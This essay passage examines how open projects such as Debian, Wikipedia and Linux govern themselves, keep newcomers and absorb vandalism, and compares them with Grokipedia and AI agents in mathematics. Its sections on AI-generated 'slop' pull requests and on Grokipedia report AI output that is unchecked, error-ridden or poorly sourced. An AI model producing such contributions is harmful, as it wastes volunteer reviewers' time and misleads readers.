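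*The Emergence of Governance in an Open Source Community* (O'Mahony and Ferraro, 2007) covers the first 13 years of Debian, a complete operating system built around the Linux kernel by more than 1,000 people in over 40 countries. It draws on interviews with 48 contributors and an analysis of 17,317 mailing-list messages and 34 election platforms.

Debian's founder ran it informally and then handed it to a deputy without asking anyone. The deputy began calling himself president and started a series of reorganizations. Members persuaded him to withdraw from the project's first leadership election, and a third leader organized the writing of a constitution, which 357 developers ratified. The constitution created an elected leader with a one-year term and very little power. The leader has no more control than any other member over what goes into the code, and members can overrule or recall the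 leader by vote. A separate technical committee settles disputes between developers, but it needs a three-quarters majority to overrule a developer. In 2006, members unhappy with their leader tried to recall him and lost the vote.

O'Mahony and Ferraro also studied who had joined the leadership team in 2003, using data on 815 developers. Members of the team maintained hardly more software packages than average (10.9 against 9.3), but far more people used those packages. They had also met 43 other developers in person, against about nine for the average developer. So personal connections seem to matter even in a project whose members pride themselves on judging people by their code. But the leadership team in the data seems to have had only about eight people, too few to learn much from a model with seven explanatory variables.

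Like Debian, the FreeBSD operating system, the Apache web server and the Python programming language have all moved from founder leadership to some form of community governance, according to *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (2025). These are prominent projects that survived long enough to need formal rules, so they are weak evidence about the typical project.

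### What the leaders can't do

The usual reply to the hidden-hierarchy objection is that these leaders, unlike managers, can't order anyone to do a task or stop anyone from leaving with a complete copy of the work.

Under Debian's constitution, nobody is obliged to work for the project, and anyone can turn down a task. One candidate for leader wrote in 2005 that leadership in such organizations "lacks the instruments of power" found in business. The deputy who had called himself president said that he had to lead where people would follow or "they would just walk off".

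| | Can leaders order someone to do a task? | Who has the last word on what goes in? | Can the loser carry on with a copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software firm | Yes | A manager | No, the firm owns the code |
| Linux | No, though an employer may | Torvalds | Yes |
| Debian | No | Usually the package's maintainer | Yes |
| Wikipedia | No | Whoever is left after the talk-page argument | Yes |

The last column shows a limit on what a refusal does. After a long quarrel with the developer Kent Overstreet, Torvalds removed Overstreet's file system, bcachefs, from the kernel in 2025. Overstreet went on developing bcachefs and distributes it as an add-on, whereas a fired programmer would have had to leave the code behind. He lost the convenience of having it in the main copy, where people who change other parts of the kernel have to keep his part working too.

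Forking can also discipline unelected leaders. In early 2002, Spanish-speaking contributors left Wikipedia and set up their own encyclopedia, partly because they feared that Wikipedia would carry advertising. Wales ruled out advertising, and later that year the site moved from a .com address to a .org one, probably in part because of the split. In 2024 the company behind Redis, a widely used database, adopted a more restrictive licence, and within days several of its main outside developers had started a fork called Valkey, backed by Amazon and Google.

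But forking a project takes a lot of work. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (2024) describes a fork as a request that developers vote against the current leadership by abandoning the original project, and as a disruptive event to avoid whenever possible. If a bad leader wasted five hours of each contributor's time a year, and moving to a fork took each of them forty hours, they would gain from moving only if the problem was likely to last more than eight years and most of the others moved too. So a leader can be quite annoying before anyone forks the project. A Linux fork would take even more work, since its developers would have to keep absorbing thousands of changes from the original or fall behind it.

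Bad leaders may even be safer when members can leave easily. Shaw and Hill note that some research on voluntary associations predicts less democracy in such groups, presumably because unhappy members leave instead of organizing. *Effective Voice* (2020) borrows the economist Albert Hirschman's "lazy monopolist", who is glad to see the most demanding customers leave. It adds that administrators of online communities can often silence or remove users without anyone else's approval.

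A hierarchy both assigns work and settles disputes. Linux and Debian each have an authority that settles disputes, and Wikipedia has one for disputes about behaviour, so these projects don't show that large groups need no authority. But Coase's puzzle was about workers who change jobs because a boss orders them to, and none of these projects has a central authority that can give such orders. They are still counterexamples in that respect, although a company can direct the kernel developers on its payroll. Linux is therefore good evidence that a product can have strict central control over its contents without a central employer.

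### How Wikipedia lost its newcomers

Refusing work also does harm that appears only later. The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia (people who make at least five edits a month) peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then fell for years.

Halfaker and colleagues studied whether Wikipedia's newcomers had become worse or were being treated worse. They drew 100 new editors from each half-year between 2001 and 2011 and had experienced Wikipedians judge their first edits without seeing the dates. The share judged to be at least trying to help fell from 92% in early 2005 to 80% in early 2006, then stayed about level. The treatment of these well-meaning newcomers changed much more. Between early 2006 and early 2007, the share who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%. The share still editing two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7% and didn't recover.

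"The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System" attributes Wikipedia's loss of new editors to the defences it built during its rapid growth. A patroller using the Huggle tool can reject an edit in a second. When a new editor went to the talk page to discuss a revert, patrollers who had used Huggle replied 7% of the time, against 56% for people who reverted by hand in 2010. The rules also hardened. Editors adopted 27 of 217 proposed policies in 2005, but only 16 policies were proposed in 2011.

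Well-meaning newcomers whose first edits were reverted had about 40% lower odds of staying, after allowing for other differences. But the study's figures imply that reverts probably weren't the main cause of the decline in survival. Even if all the additional reverted newcomers had quit for good, that would explain only about three of the fourteen percentage points by which survival fell. Warnings, deleted articles and many complicated rules may have driven away people whose edits weren't reverted. Survival also fell year by year for reasons the regression doesn't identify.

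A replication is evidence against one candidate explanation, the rise of Facebook and smartphones over the same period. Community Data Science Collective's *Revisiting the 'Rise and Decline'* (2018) reports on 769 Wikia wikis, which grew, levelled off and declined at similar ages but in different calendar years. Newcomers there were also reverted more and stayed less as the wikis got older. Most of these wikis had few bots or patrolling tools, so a wiki can evidently decline without them, which weakens the case for blaming Huggle in particular. The Signpost (2020), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, published charts showing a similar rise and decline in other large language editions. University of Washington (2025) described research finding that new content on successful peer-production sites tends to decline after five to seven years.

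Welcoming newcomers more warmly has helped only a little. *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (2023) describes an experiment on 27 non-English Wikipedias that gave newcomers a starting page with suggested tasks. Among 244,060 people, the page slightly increased the share who made a first edit, but had no effect on how many stayed, how much they edited or the quality of their edits. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026), which summarizes these results, still describes the editor population as declining since 2007. On the English edition, most of the decline came before about 2014, and the number of editors then held fairly steady for years, well below the peak.

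Wikipedia kept growing and gaining readers despite the loss of newcomers, but that loss left fewer people to check a larger encyclopedia.

### When contributions cost almost nothing

Benkler's condition was that a contribution must be worth more than the effort of checking it. Before AI, writing a plausible patch usually took longer than reading one, which kept most careless people from sending anything. Now a contributor can generate hundreds of lines from a one-sentence prompt, while the maintainer still has to work out whether the code is correct, safe and wanted. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, call this the generation–verification asymmetry.

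The effect is clear at curl, a widely used program for transferring data, which paid rewards for reports of security flaws. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) found that more than 15% of these reports used to describe a real vulnerability, but from 2025 fewer than 5% did. Curl's developers therefore went from reading fewer than seven reports per real flaw to more than twenty. They ended the rewards in January 2026.

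The best count of bad AI contributions so far comes from *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026). The researchers searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects for pull requests (changes proposed by outsiders) that maintainers had labelled or retitled as "slop" or something similar. They found 1,786, opened by 1,074 people between July 2024 and July 2026. Projects received only a handful a month until the autumn of 2025, then 62 in January 2026 and a peak of 342 in May 2026. Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 (0.6%), whereas projects merged about 85% of pull requests in a large study from before AI coding tools.

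That contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the sample included only requests that maintainers had already flagged as bad. The study can't show how many AI-written changes maintainers willingly accepted, and it misses projects that close bad submissions without using the word. Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any flagged requests, and two of them, Hugging Face's Transformers library and a Python tool called Click, had 42% of the total.

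The reasons that maintainers gave also show which parts of review a machine could take over:

| Reason | Times given by maintainers |
|---|---|
| None stated | 439 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 |
| Changes made no sense | 122 |
| Simply looked AI-generated | 117 |
| Pointless change | 92 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 |
| Author's profile | 82 |
| Duplicate of another request | 76 |
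| No sufficient evidence of testing | 67 |
| Did not fix the problem | 64 |
| Would not build | 42 |

A program can check whether code builds or whether the author has attached test results. At curl, no person looks at a pull request until it has passed about 200 automated tests, and curl's author says that pull requests haven't been a problem. But deciding that a change is pointless takes knowledge of the project. Maintainers closed 90% of the cases that were closed.

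Contributors could also do more of the checking themselves. Gao and colleagues designed a file in which a project lists the evidence each kind of change needs, so that a contributor's AI agent can prepare that evidence. In a trial with 15 participants, reviewers correctly identified the risk level of a change in 37 of 38 cases with this material and in 15 of 37 without it. The trial was small, and the researchers were testing their own system.

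When a firm has too much code and too few reviewers, a manager can move programmers to reviewing. Open projects lack this option, because the freedom from orders that makes Linux a counterexample also means nobody can tell volunteers to review other people's patches.

### New limits on outsiders

Projects have responded mainly by restricting outside contributions. In February 2026 GitHub began letting maintainers limit pull requests to approved collaborators or switch them off. In June it added a cap on how many pull requests a single outsider can have open, and an option to let only collaborators report problems. Chiang is most worried about the last option, since reporting problems is the main way people who don't write code take part.

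Projects have set their own rules on AI-generated contributions. Click bans them, while Transformers has turned them away from first-time contributors. Others ask for disclosure or a description written by a person. Of 221 large or important projects whose AI policies one website tracked in November 2026, 24 banned such contributions and most of the others accepted them with conditions. The same month, the ESLint project, which makes a tool that checks JavaScript code, ended its paid contributor programme, as Gooding (2026) reported in *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration*.

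These limits reduce the volume of submissions. They do much less against malicious contributors, who may already have trusted accounts.

They mostly burden honest newcomers. Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain the Apache DataFusion database software, describes how his reviewing has changed in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (Lamb, 2026). He used to give new contributors priority because the project needed programmers and he saw teaching them as an investment. Now some outsiders submit more than ten pull requests in a day and answer his comments with what look like unedited AI replies, while long-standing contributors wait weeks for a review. If he only wanted AI-written code, he could get it from an AI himself. He therefore plans to put actual users, past contributors and established accounts first. He admits that this makes it harder for people with no track record to build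 one, but expects motivated ones to find a way.

Raskin and colleagues cite a study of 294 projects by Afroz and colleagues, which found that as the number of pull requests rose in 2025, the share accepted fell and one-time contributors lost ground relative to others. GitHub's newest exemption from the cap, added in October, also favours established users, since it can go to older accounts and to people whose work the project has already merged.

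Wikipedia's patrolling tools also saved time for volunteers facing a flood of edits, and the share of well-meaning newcomers who stayed fell by more than half within a year. Open-source maintainers have a stronger case for filtering contributions, because far more of what they reject is worthless. But maintainers were once strangers too, and someone took the time to read their first patches. A project that stops reading patches from strangers will eventually run short of reviewers.

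## How open projects have fared against their rivals

Linux and Wikipedia get more work from strangers than they can comfortably check, but most open projects attract hardly any contributors. Because these two are the most famous successes of open production, they are a poor guide to how it usually fares, so it helps to start with the forgotten projects.

### How many open projects succeed

For their 2012 book *Internet Success*, Schweik and English collected data on 174,333 projects from SourceForge, the website that hosted much of the world's open-source software in the 2000s. They split each project's life into two stages. A project is in "initiation" until it releases a version that outsiders can download, and in "growth" after that.

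*Reclassifying Success and Tragedy in FLOSS Projects*, which replicates earlier work by the same researchers, lists the tests for whether a free/libre and open-source software (FLOSS) project has succeeded or been abandoned. A project that has released nothing a year after registering counts as abandoned in initiation. One that makes one or two releases and then no more for a year counts as abandoned in growth. To succeed in growth, a project needs three meaningful releases spread over at least six months, and at least a few users.

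Schweik and English had enough information to classify 145,475 projects. MediaShift (2013) reported that 17% of these, or about 25,000, were successful and that 46% never reached a first release. The other 37% released something and then stopped, which brings the number of abandoned projects to about 121,000. The standard for success was low enough that a calendar program with a few dozen users could meet it.

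Abandoned projects haven't always failed. As Wheeler (2012) noted in a review of Schweik and English's book, another project had sometimes absorbed the code, or the developer had only wanted to practise. Schweik and English originally used the word "tragedy" for abandonment but later dropped it. About half of new American businesses also close within five years, though the two rates aren't really comparable, because registering a project on SourceForge took minutes and starting a business usually takes savings.

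A high failure rate matters less when each failure takes up a few of somebody's free evenings and everyone can copy the successes. So the SourceForge numbers are only mild evidence against open production as a way to make good software, but much stronger evidence that Linux's success is a poor reason to predict that a particular open project will beat a particular company.

### The encyclopedias before Wikipedia

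Wikipedia's failed predecessors are more informative than the average SourceForge project because they were also trying to make a collaborative online encyclopedia. *Almost Wikipedia* (Hill, 2011) compared Wikipedia with seven earlier attempts. The Nieman Foundation's report on Hill's early results listed them: Interpedia (1993–94), The Distributed Encyclopedia (1997–98), Everything2 (from 1998), h2g2 (from 1999), The Info Network (2000–2003), Nupedia (2000–2003) and GNUpedia (2001), which merged with Nupedia. All seven sought articles from scattered contributors, and none came close to Wikipedia's size.

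Hill suggested four reasons why contributors preferred Wikipedia:

- It offered a familiar product. Everyone knew what an encyclopedia article looked like, so newcomers could start without instructions, while several of the earlier projects were trying to reinvent the encyclopedia.
- Its founders concentrated on getting articles written and used simple existing software. Some of the others spent their energy on technology.
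- Contributing took very little effort.
- Nobody owned an article. On Everything2 each piece carried its writer's name and other people couldn't rewrite it, which made it hard to improve.

Nupedia was a familiar kind of product but was slow and difficult to contribute to, while Everything2 was easy to contribute to but few people recognized it as an encyclopedia. According to Copyright Evidence's *Hill (2013)*, a catalogue entry on the finished study, Hill drew on 11 interviews and 3,000 pages of archives and attributed Wikipedia's success to combining a familiar product with a new way of organizing the work.

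This account is plausible, but Hill was weighing four explanations against eight cases with only one winner, and he knew which project had won before he started. Early luck could also explain much of the result, since an encyclopedia with slightly more articles attracts more readers, some of whom become editors, and a small lead can grow quickly. Whatever the reason, seven projects with dispersed contributors failed at the same job within a decade, so having dispersed contributors was far from enough to ensure success.

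### Wikipedia against Britannica and Encarta

Wikipedia also had paid rivals. In December 2005 the journal *Nature* sent experts pairs of articles on scientific subjects, one from Wikipedia and one from *Britannica*, without telling them which was which. It got 42 usable reviews. The experts found 162 errors, omissions or misleading statements in the Wikipedia articles and 123 in the *Britannica* ones, about four per article against three. They found eight serious errors, such as misunderstandings of an important concept, four in each encyclopedia.

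In March 2006 Britannica published a long reply, *Fatally Flawed*, demanding a retraction. It said that *Nature* had sent reviewers fragments of articles, taken some text from Britannica's yearbook and its encyclopedia for younger readers, and not checked whether the reviewers' corrections were right. It also objected that *Nature* had presented the result as a near tie when Wikipedia had a third more errors. *Nature* refused to retract. Britannica had a point about the presentation, and probably about some of the articles. But Wikipedia was not yet five years old at the time of the comparison and had no paid editors, so even a gap of one third was far smaller than most people would have guessed.

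Later studies are mostly favorable to Wikipedia, though few compare it with *Britannica*. In 2012 researchers from Oxford and the training company Epic had academics compare a small sample of articles in three languages, and Wikipedia scored higher overall than the alternatives. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, paid for the study. In 2014 pharmacologists compared Wikipedia's information on 100 common drugs with standard textbooks and found it 99.7% accurate but only about 84% complete. In 2018 Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu compared nearly 4,000 pairs of articles on American politics and found Wikipedia further to the left than *Britannica* and more slanted overall, though the difference was smaller for articles with more revisions.

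Accuracy doesn't seem to have decided the contest, though. Britannica sold 120,000 printed sets in 1990 but only 40,000 in 1996, five years before Wikipedia began. Families were buying computers, and Microsoft's *Encarta* came on a disc for a small fraction of the price, sometimes free with the machine. So Microsoft, a hierarchical company, did much of the damage to Britannica that people credit to Wikipedia's volunteers.

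Wikipedia then beat Microsoft's *Encarta*. *Encarta* had about 62,000 articles at its height, while the English Wikipedia had more than 2.5 million by early 2009. That January, Wikipedia received 97% of Americans' visits to online encyclopedias and *Encarta* about 1%, according to the traffic firm Hitwise. Microsoft had tried letting readers suggest changes, which its staff checked before publishing, but it gave up on *Encarta* that March. This case is a better test than *Britannica* because Wikipedia and *Encarta* were both digital and Microsoft had far more money than Wikipedia. Price could still explain the result, though, since Microsoft charged for full access to *Encarta*.

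### Where Linux won and where it lost

Linux competes in several markets, with very different results. The figures here are for 2025 and come from the survey firm W3Techs for websites; from StatCounter, which counts visits to web pages, for phones and desktops; and from the TOP500 list for supercomputers.

| Market | Linux's position | Who puts together the finished product |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers | All 500 of the fastest | Laboratories and specialist manufacturers |
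| Websites | Windows runs about one site in ten, and Linux most of the others | Hosting companies and the sites' own engineers |
| Smartphones | About seven in ten, through Android | Google and the phone makers |
| Desktops and laptops | Roughly 3–5% | Volunteers and a few fairly small companies |

The kernel is much the same in all four rows, so its quality can't explain the difference. One explanation is that engineers choose the system for a server, and they can fix Linux when it breaks. A company with 10,000 servers also saves 10,000 licence fees by switching, enough to pay many engineers.

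Servers are also easy to change one at a time. They communicate with browsers through public standards, so a visitor can't tell which operating system a website runs on. A desktop computer is mainly useful for the programs it runs, and for many years the important ones, such as Microsoft Office, Photoshop and most games, ran on Windows but not Linux. Software companies wrote for Windows because the users were there, and the users stayed because of the software. Manufacturers also sold computers with Windows already installed, so choosing Linux took effort even though it was free.

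Munich's city government moved some 15,000 staff computers to its own version of Linux over about a decade, but in 2017 the council voted to go back to Windows, partly because of complaints about exchanging documents and using specialized programs.

In 2005 Google bought the company developing Android, a phone operating system built on Linux. It wrote most of what the user sees and gave the system free to manufacturers that needed something to sell against Apple's iPhone. Valve did something similar with the Steam Deck, a handheld games machine that runs Windows games on Linux. Linux has generally reached people who can't program when a company with a single chain of command has built a product around it. I'd count Android phones as a win for Linux but only partly for dispersed production.

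### Grokipedia

The clearest contest between an open project and an AI-run one began on 27 October 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk considered politically biased. Grok, xAI's language model, writes the articles and accepts or rejects corrections that readers suggest through a form.

Grokipedia started with 885,279 articles, about 12% of the English Wikipedia's total. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected nearly all of them and compared them with Wikipedia's. Grokipedia's selection favored popular topics, and the matching Wikipedia pages accounted for about 69% of the English edition's traffic that month. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, estimated that a Wikipedia page with few readers had about a 0.5% chance of appearing in Grokipedia, compared with 83% for the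 most-read pages.

Much of the text came from Wikipedia too. A notice on 56% of the articles said that xAI had adapted them from Wikipedia, whose licence allows this. Triedman and Mantzarlis compared the articles with Wikipedia's using a program that gives similar lists of numbers to passages with similar meanings. Articles with the notice scored 90% for similarity, and those without it scored 77%. Some articles without the notice were also copies. One, on an Indian power station, repeated Wikipedia's grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996".

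Unlike most free riders on open projects, Grokipedia competes with Wikipedia for readers. So far it doesn't seem to have drawn readers or editors away. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) describes a study by Leung and Strumpf of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies. Those with a Grokipedia counterpart got more readers and more human editing after Grokipedia launched.

Grokipedia's sources are worse by most measures. Wikipedia's editors keep a list that rates sources they often argue about. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles cited at least one source blacklisted there, against 0.6% of Wikipedia's. Wikipedia ought to do well on its own editors' list, but it also did better on ratings from outside experts. These results are for Grokipedia's launch version. The next version was much less wordy, according to *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026).

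In September 2026, Mehdizadeh and colleagues again compared Wikipedia with Grokipedia, using 1,000 pairs of articles from among Wikipedia's most heavily revised. The share of academic sources was 2.7 times higher in Wikipedia, and the share of user-generated sources, such as social media posts, was 4.9 times higher in Grokipedia. Grokipedia also cited itself 269 times across 29 articles. These figures don't measure accuracy, but the fact-checking site PolitiFact examined what Grokipedia had added to Wikipedia's text and often found it unsupported or misleading.

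By August 2026 Grokipedia had more than six million articles, close to the English Wikipedia's seven million, but its readership hadn't kept pace. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, cite an estimate of 6.7 million visits in June. They also cite a count in which AI systems used Grokipedia as a source about 356,000 times and Wikipedia 25 million times.

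### The halt in April 2026

DiResta and Robertson noticed that some suggested corrections had been waiting for more than six weeks. At first they wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, so they submitted the dull, easily verified fact that Musk's company SpaceX had begun selling shares to the public in June. Grok didn't respond, and other users' suggestions of the same fact were also waiting.

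They then looked at the most popular pages, where activity should have been easiest to see. Grokipedia publishes no ranking, but its search box suggests the most-viewed titles containing whatever word a visitor types. They entered the 10,000 most common words from Grokipedia's titles and found more than 300,000 pages. They examined 34,519 pages with at least one suggested edit, which had 225,496 suggestions in total, and found no decision from the previous three months. On the page about ChatGPT, Grok had approved 12 suggestions on 24 April and had made no decisions since. Across the sample, 13,002 suggestions were still undecided.

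Grok might still have been changing articles without using the public queue. To test this, DiResta and Robertson compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the text.

Junk submissions don't explain the halt. Factual updates made up 97% of submissions, and Grok had accepted 76.5% of them before the halt. In the first few months, a typical decision took about three minutes. Grok itself made more than three-quarters of the suggestions by early 2026, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). Grok's suggestions stopped in stages between March and mid-April, before the queue froze, which suggests that the cause was inside the company. DiResta and Robertson couldn't tell whether xAI was preparing a new version or had lost interest.

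Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, reported that Grokipedia resumed updating in late September. Adair, who founded PolitiFact, found 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about him. A second Grokipedia article credited him with another Bill Adair's minor league baseball career. Wikipedia's 700-word article about him had no errors, though it dwelt on trivial events and included no criticism of him. Adair thought Grok was good at finding obscure details and that Wikipedia's editors could learn from this.

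The halt is decent evidence that an encyclopedia controlled by one company depends on that company's commitment. Thirteen people had made 42.6% of all the human suggestions, nearly 40,000 of them, and one had sent more than 8,000 corrections. They cared about Grokipedia but couldn't keep it going, because only Grok could approve a change and only xAI could restart Grok. When an active Wikipedia editor quits, the others carry on. Companies have dropped encyclopedias before, as Microsoft did with *Encarta* and Google did in 2012 with Knol, its collection of signed articles by volunteers. But Google has kept its search index current for more than 25 years, because its income depends on it. An encyclopedia that mattered as much to its owner would probably not stay frozen for five months.

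Grokipedia is much weaker evidence about what AI can do. Grok was reviewing suggestions in minutes until somebody or something stopped it, so the halt doesn't reveal a limit on the model's ability. The errors do count against the system that xAI built, but a second agent checking each claim could catch mistakes like confusing two men with the same name. Nobody has yet reported the results of a company spending heavily on an encyclopedia with today's best models and accuracy as the main goal.

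### Mathematics

In mathematics, AI has moved ahead of open collaboration. The best-known open effort began in January 2009, when the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a hard problem by discussing it in public comments. He called this a Polymath project and chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns lines on a noughts-and-crosses board with many dimensions. According to the theorem, any fixed fraction of the cells, however small, must include a complete line if the board has enough dimensions. Mathematicians already had a difficult proof, but Gowers wanted a more elementary one. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 substantive comments and found one.

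A later Polymath project worked on gaps between prime numbers. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are less than 70 million apart. The Polymath group improved his argument and reduced the number to 4,680. James Maynard, also working alone, then found a different method that gave 600, and the group, which Maynard had joined, used it to reach 246. The group was very good at improving existing methods, but the new methods came from individuals. Several other Polymath projects stalled.

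Polymath relied on experts reading each other's comments, which limited its size. Terence Tao's Equational Theories Project, which began in September 2024, avoided most of that reading. Its goal was to determine which of 4,694 simple algebraic laws, such as x·y = y·x, imply which others. Checking every pair in both directions gave about 22 million questions. Contributors wrote their answers in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so they did not have to know or trust one another. A few dozen people, relying heavily on conventional automated proof software, settled all the questions in under seven months.

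In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to a much more famous problem: whether a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for an answer. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to prove that it can. Under a smooth outside force, which the official problem allows, the speed of the fluid can become infinite. A computer has checked the proof. If every agent ran the whole time, they worked 880,000 hours, or roughly 440 years for one person working full-time, though an agent's hour is hardly equivalent to a person's.

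No open project had made a comparable attempt on Navier–Stokes, so this wasn't a direct contest. The selection problem also applies, since a company can announce the problems its agents solve and not mention the ones they don't. Even so, no Polymath project has come close to a result of this size.

Agents are better suited to mathematics than to writing an encyclopedia, because a program can check whether a proof works but can't reliably check whether Grok's biographies are right. A proof also needs no upkeep, so it keeps its value even if the owner loses interest the next day. Tao's project showed that automatic checking helps dispersed people too, but they can't easily put 10,000 agents on one problem for four days.

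The credit is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up their method after hearing about their unpublished work. According to Live Science, OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that what Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool in the previous two months could not have influenced its model. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, which relied heavily on AI. Tao explained on his blog that month that it shows the flow can break down with no outside force. So two people using AI obtained a stronger result than the 10,000 agents had ten weeks earlier, although one of the two worked at a leading AI company.

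The dispute could discourage open collaboration regardless of who is right. Polymath worked because people posted half-finished ideas where anyone could read them. That was fairly safe when a stranger would have needed months to finish an idea before they did, but a company with enough AI agents might now need only a few days.

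## What one participant's betrayal costs the rest

Openness now puts mathematicians' half-finished ideas at risk, but it also protects a group from its own members. An open project can't interview strangers before they join, and some join to wreck it. Linux and Wikipedia have had many such saboteurs without lasting damage, largely because of the kind of work these projects do. Strikes and rebellions have much less of this protection.

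Defection means betraying the group's effort by sabotage, informing, desertion or cheating. It can be much worse than free-riding, which merely adds nothing, because a defector can destroy what others have made.

### Why a vandal does so little harm

Suppose someone spends a minute replacing Wikipedia's article on Portugal with an insult. Wikipedia's software keeps every earlier version, so any editor can restore the article in seconds. The edit is also public, so a patroller or bot will probably notice it.

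Linux developers get similar protection from working on copies. A programmer who sabotages her own copy of the kernel harms nobody else unless a maintainer accepts the change. If one does, the project's history shows who wrote each line, so maintainers can remove the bad code and review everything else she submitted. Users who distrust the new version can keep running the old one.

Open-source and other peer-production projects can revert a bad change, so a saboteur does little more harm than a free rider, as long as somebody notices in time. An armed group can't undo a betrayal this way, for example when a soldier opens the gate to the enemy at night.

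### How long vandalism lasts

Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007), in *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, measured damage to articles by how many readers saw it. They found about 2.1 million incidents of damage between September 2002 and October 2006. Editors repaired 42% of them within one estimated view, but 11% lasted for more than 100 views and 0.75% for more than 1,000. About one in 270 page views (188 million of 51 billion) showed a damaged article.

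The researchers counted an incident only if an editor later restored an earlier version and the editor's comment suggested that they were repairing damage. Three people checked a sample of reverted versions by hand and found that this rule had caught 62% of the damaged ones, and that 77% of the versions it flagged were damaged. These figures imply that the true number of damaged versions was about a quarter higher than the number flagged, not counting any damage that nobody had noticed.

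Most vandals made no attempt to hide what they were doing. Of 308 incidents the judges classified, 53% involved nonsense, 28% offensive text and 20% misinformation, with some overlap.

Damage to a widely read article can go unrepaired if few of its readers are editors. In January 2006 someone deleted the whole text of the Wikipedia article "Message", and it stayed blank for 35 hours and about 120,000 views. The page was popular with people using search engines, but editors changed it only about once every 19 days, so perhaps none of the people who saw the damage ever edited Wikipedia.

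Cobb (2009), in *Study of vandalism survival times*, checked 100 random Wikipedia articles and found vandalism in the history of 25. Editors had fixed the latest case in 23 of them, in a median time of four minutes. The mean was about five days because one case had lasted 106 days. The other two cases were still unfixed when Cobb found them, and one was more than two years old. Cobb estimated that about 10% of vandalism lasts for months or years, though that rests on only three cases. Some vandals make small changes that are hard to spot, such as misspelling an obscure name or replacing a location with another plausible one.

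Wikipedia can also lose one of its defenses against vandalism without much harm. ClueBot NG, a program that reverts obvious vandalism, stopped working four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker found in *When the Levee Breaks* (2013) that the typical time to revert an edit almost doubled during these outages, but that people and other tools eventually reverted the bad edits.

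Wikimedia also describes filters that now stop some edits before they appear, but human checking has gaps. According to Wikimedia's *Wikipedia Patrolling Measurement* (2025), nobody had reviewed 68% of the edits people made to the Swedish edition in October 2024. A program that predicts reverts rated most of these low-risk, but the German and Polish editions had a noticeable share of riskier unreviewed edits. On the English edition, about 35% of reversions in 2021 and early 2022 came more than half an hour after the edit, according to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). That figure includes ordinary disagreements about content, so it doesn't show that editors have become slower at removing vandalism.

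### Sums, best shots and weakest links

Economists had usually assumed that a shared good is the sum of what each person contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways. If ten people contribute amounts x₁ to x₁₀, the group may get

- the sum, x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀, as when editors each add articles to an encyclopedia;
- the largest, as when mathematicians look for a proof and only one has to find it (Hirshleifer's "best shot");
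- the smallest, as when ten households each look after a stretch of a dyke and the river comes in at the lowest point (his "weakest link").

A fourth kind of good needs a minimum number of participants. A strike may achieve nothing until enough people walk out to stop production.

Hirshleifer showed that free-riding leads people to underprovide a weakest-link good less than a summed one, and a best-shot good more than a summed one. If the neighbours have built their stretches of the dyke two metres high, a household that stops at one metre floods itself too, so shirking leaves it worse off. But once one mathematician has found a proof, nobody needs a second, so each may wait for the others. Hirshleifer used the weakest-link case to explain why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour, since survival may then depend on everybody doing their part. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in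 *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the predictions in laboratory games where players moved in turn, and found strong support for them.

The ranking reverses when someone wants the group to fail. A household that can escape the water itself can flood its neighbours by lowering its own stretch of the dyke. But a mathematician can't prevent a proof by working badly if one colleague works well. Hirshleifer's reassuring result about weakest links therefore depends on every member wanting the group to succeed.

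Weakest-link groups can also fail without a traitor. If every household expects the others to build low, none has a reason to build high. Barbieri and Malueg showed in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* that such groups have several possible equilibria, and that even the best is inefficient when people don't know each other's costs.

### Ten people who are each 90% reliable

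Suppose each of ten people independently holds firm with probability 0.9, and anyone who doesn't contributes nothing. For each kind of good, the table gives the result and the number of people an opponent would have to win over to be certain of preventing it.

| Kind of good | Result | People an opponent must win over |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 90% of the full amount, on average | 10 |
| Best shot | Almost certain success | 10 |
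| At least eight of ten needed | 93% chance of success | 3 |
| All ten needed | 35% chance of success | 1 |

The last figure is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, and it falls quickly as the group grows. With a hundred people, a good that adds up everyone's contributions still loses a tenth on average, but a plan that needs all of them succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts.

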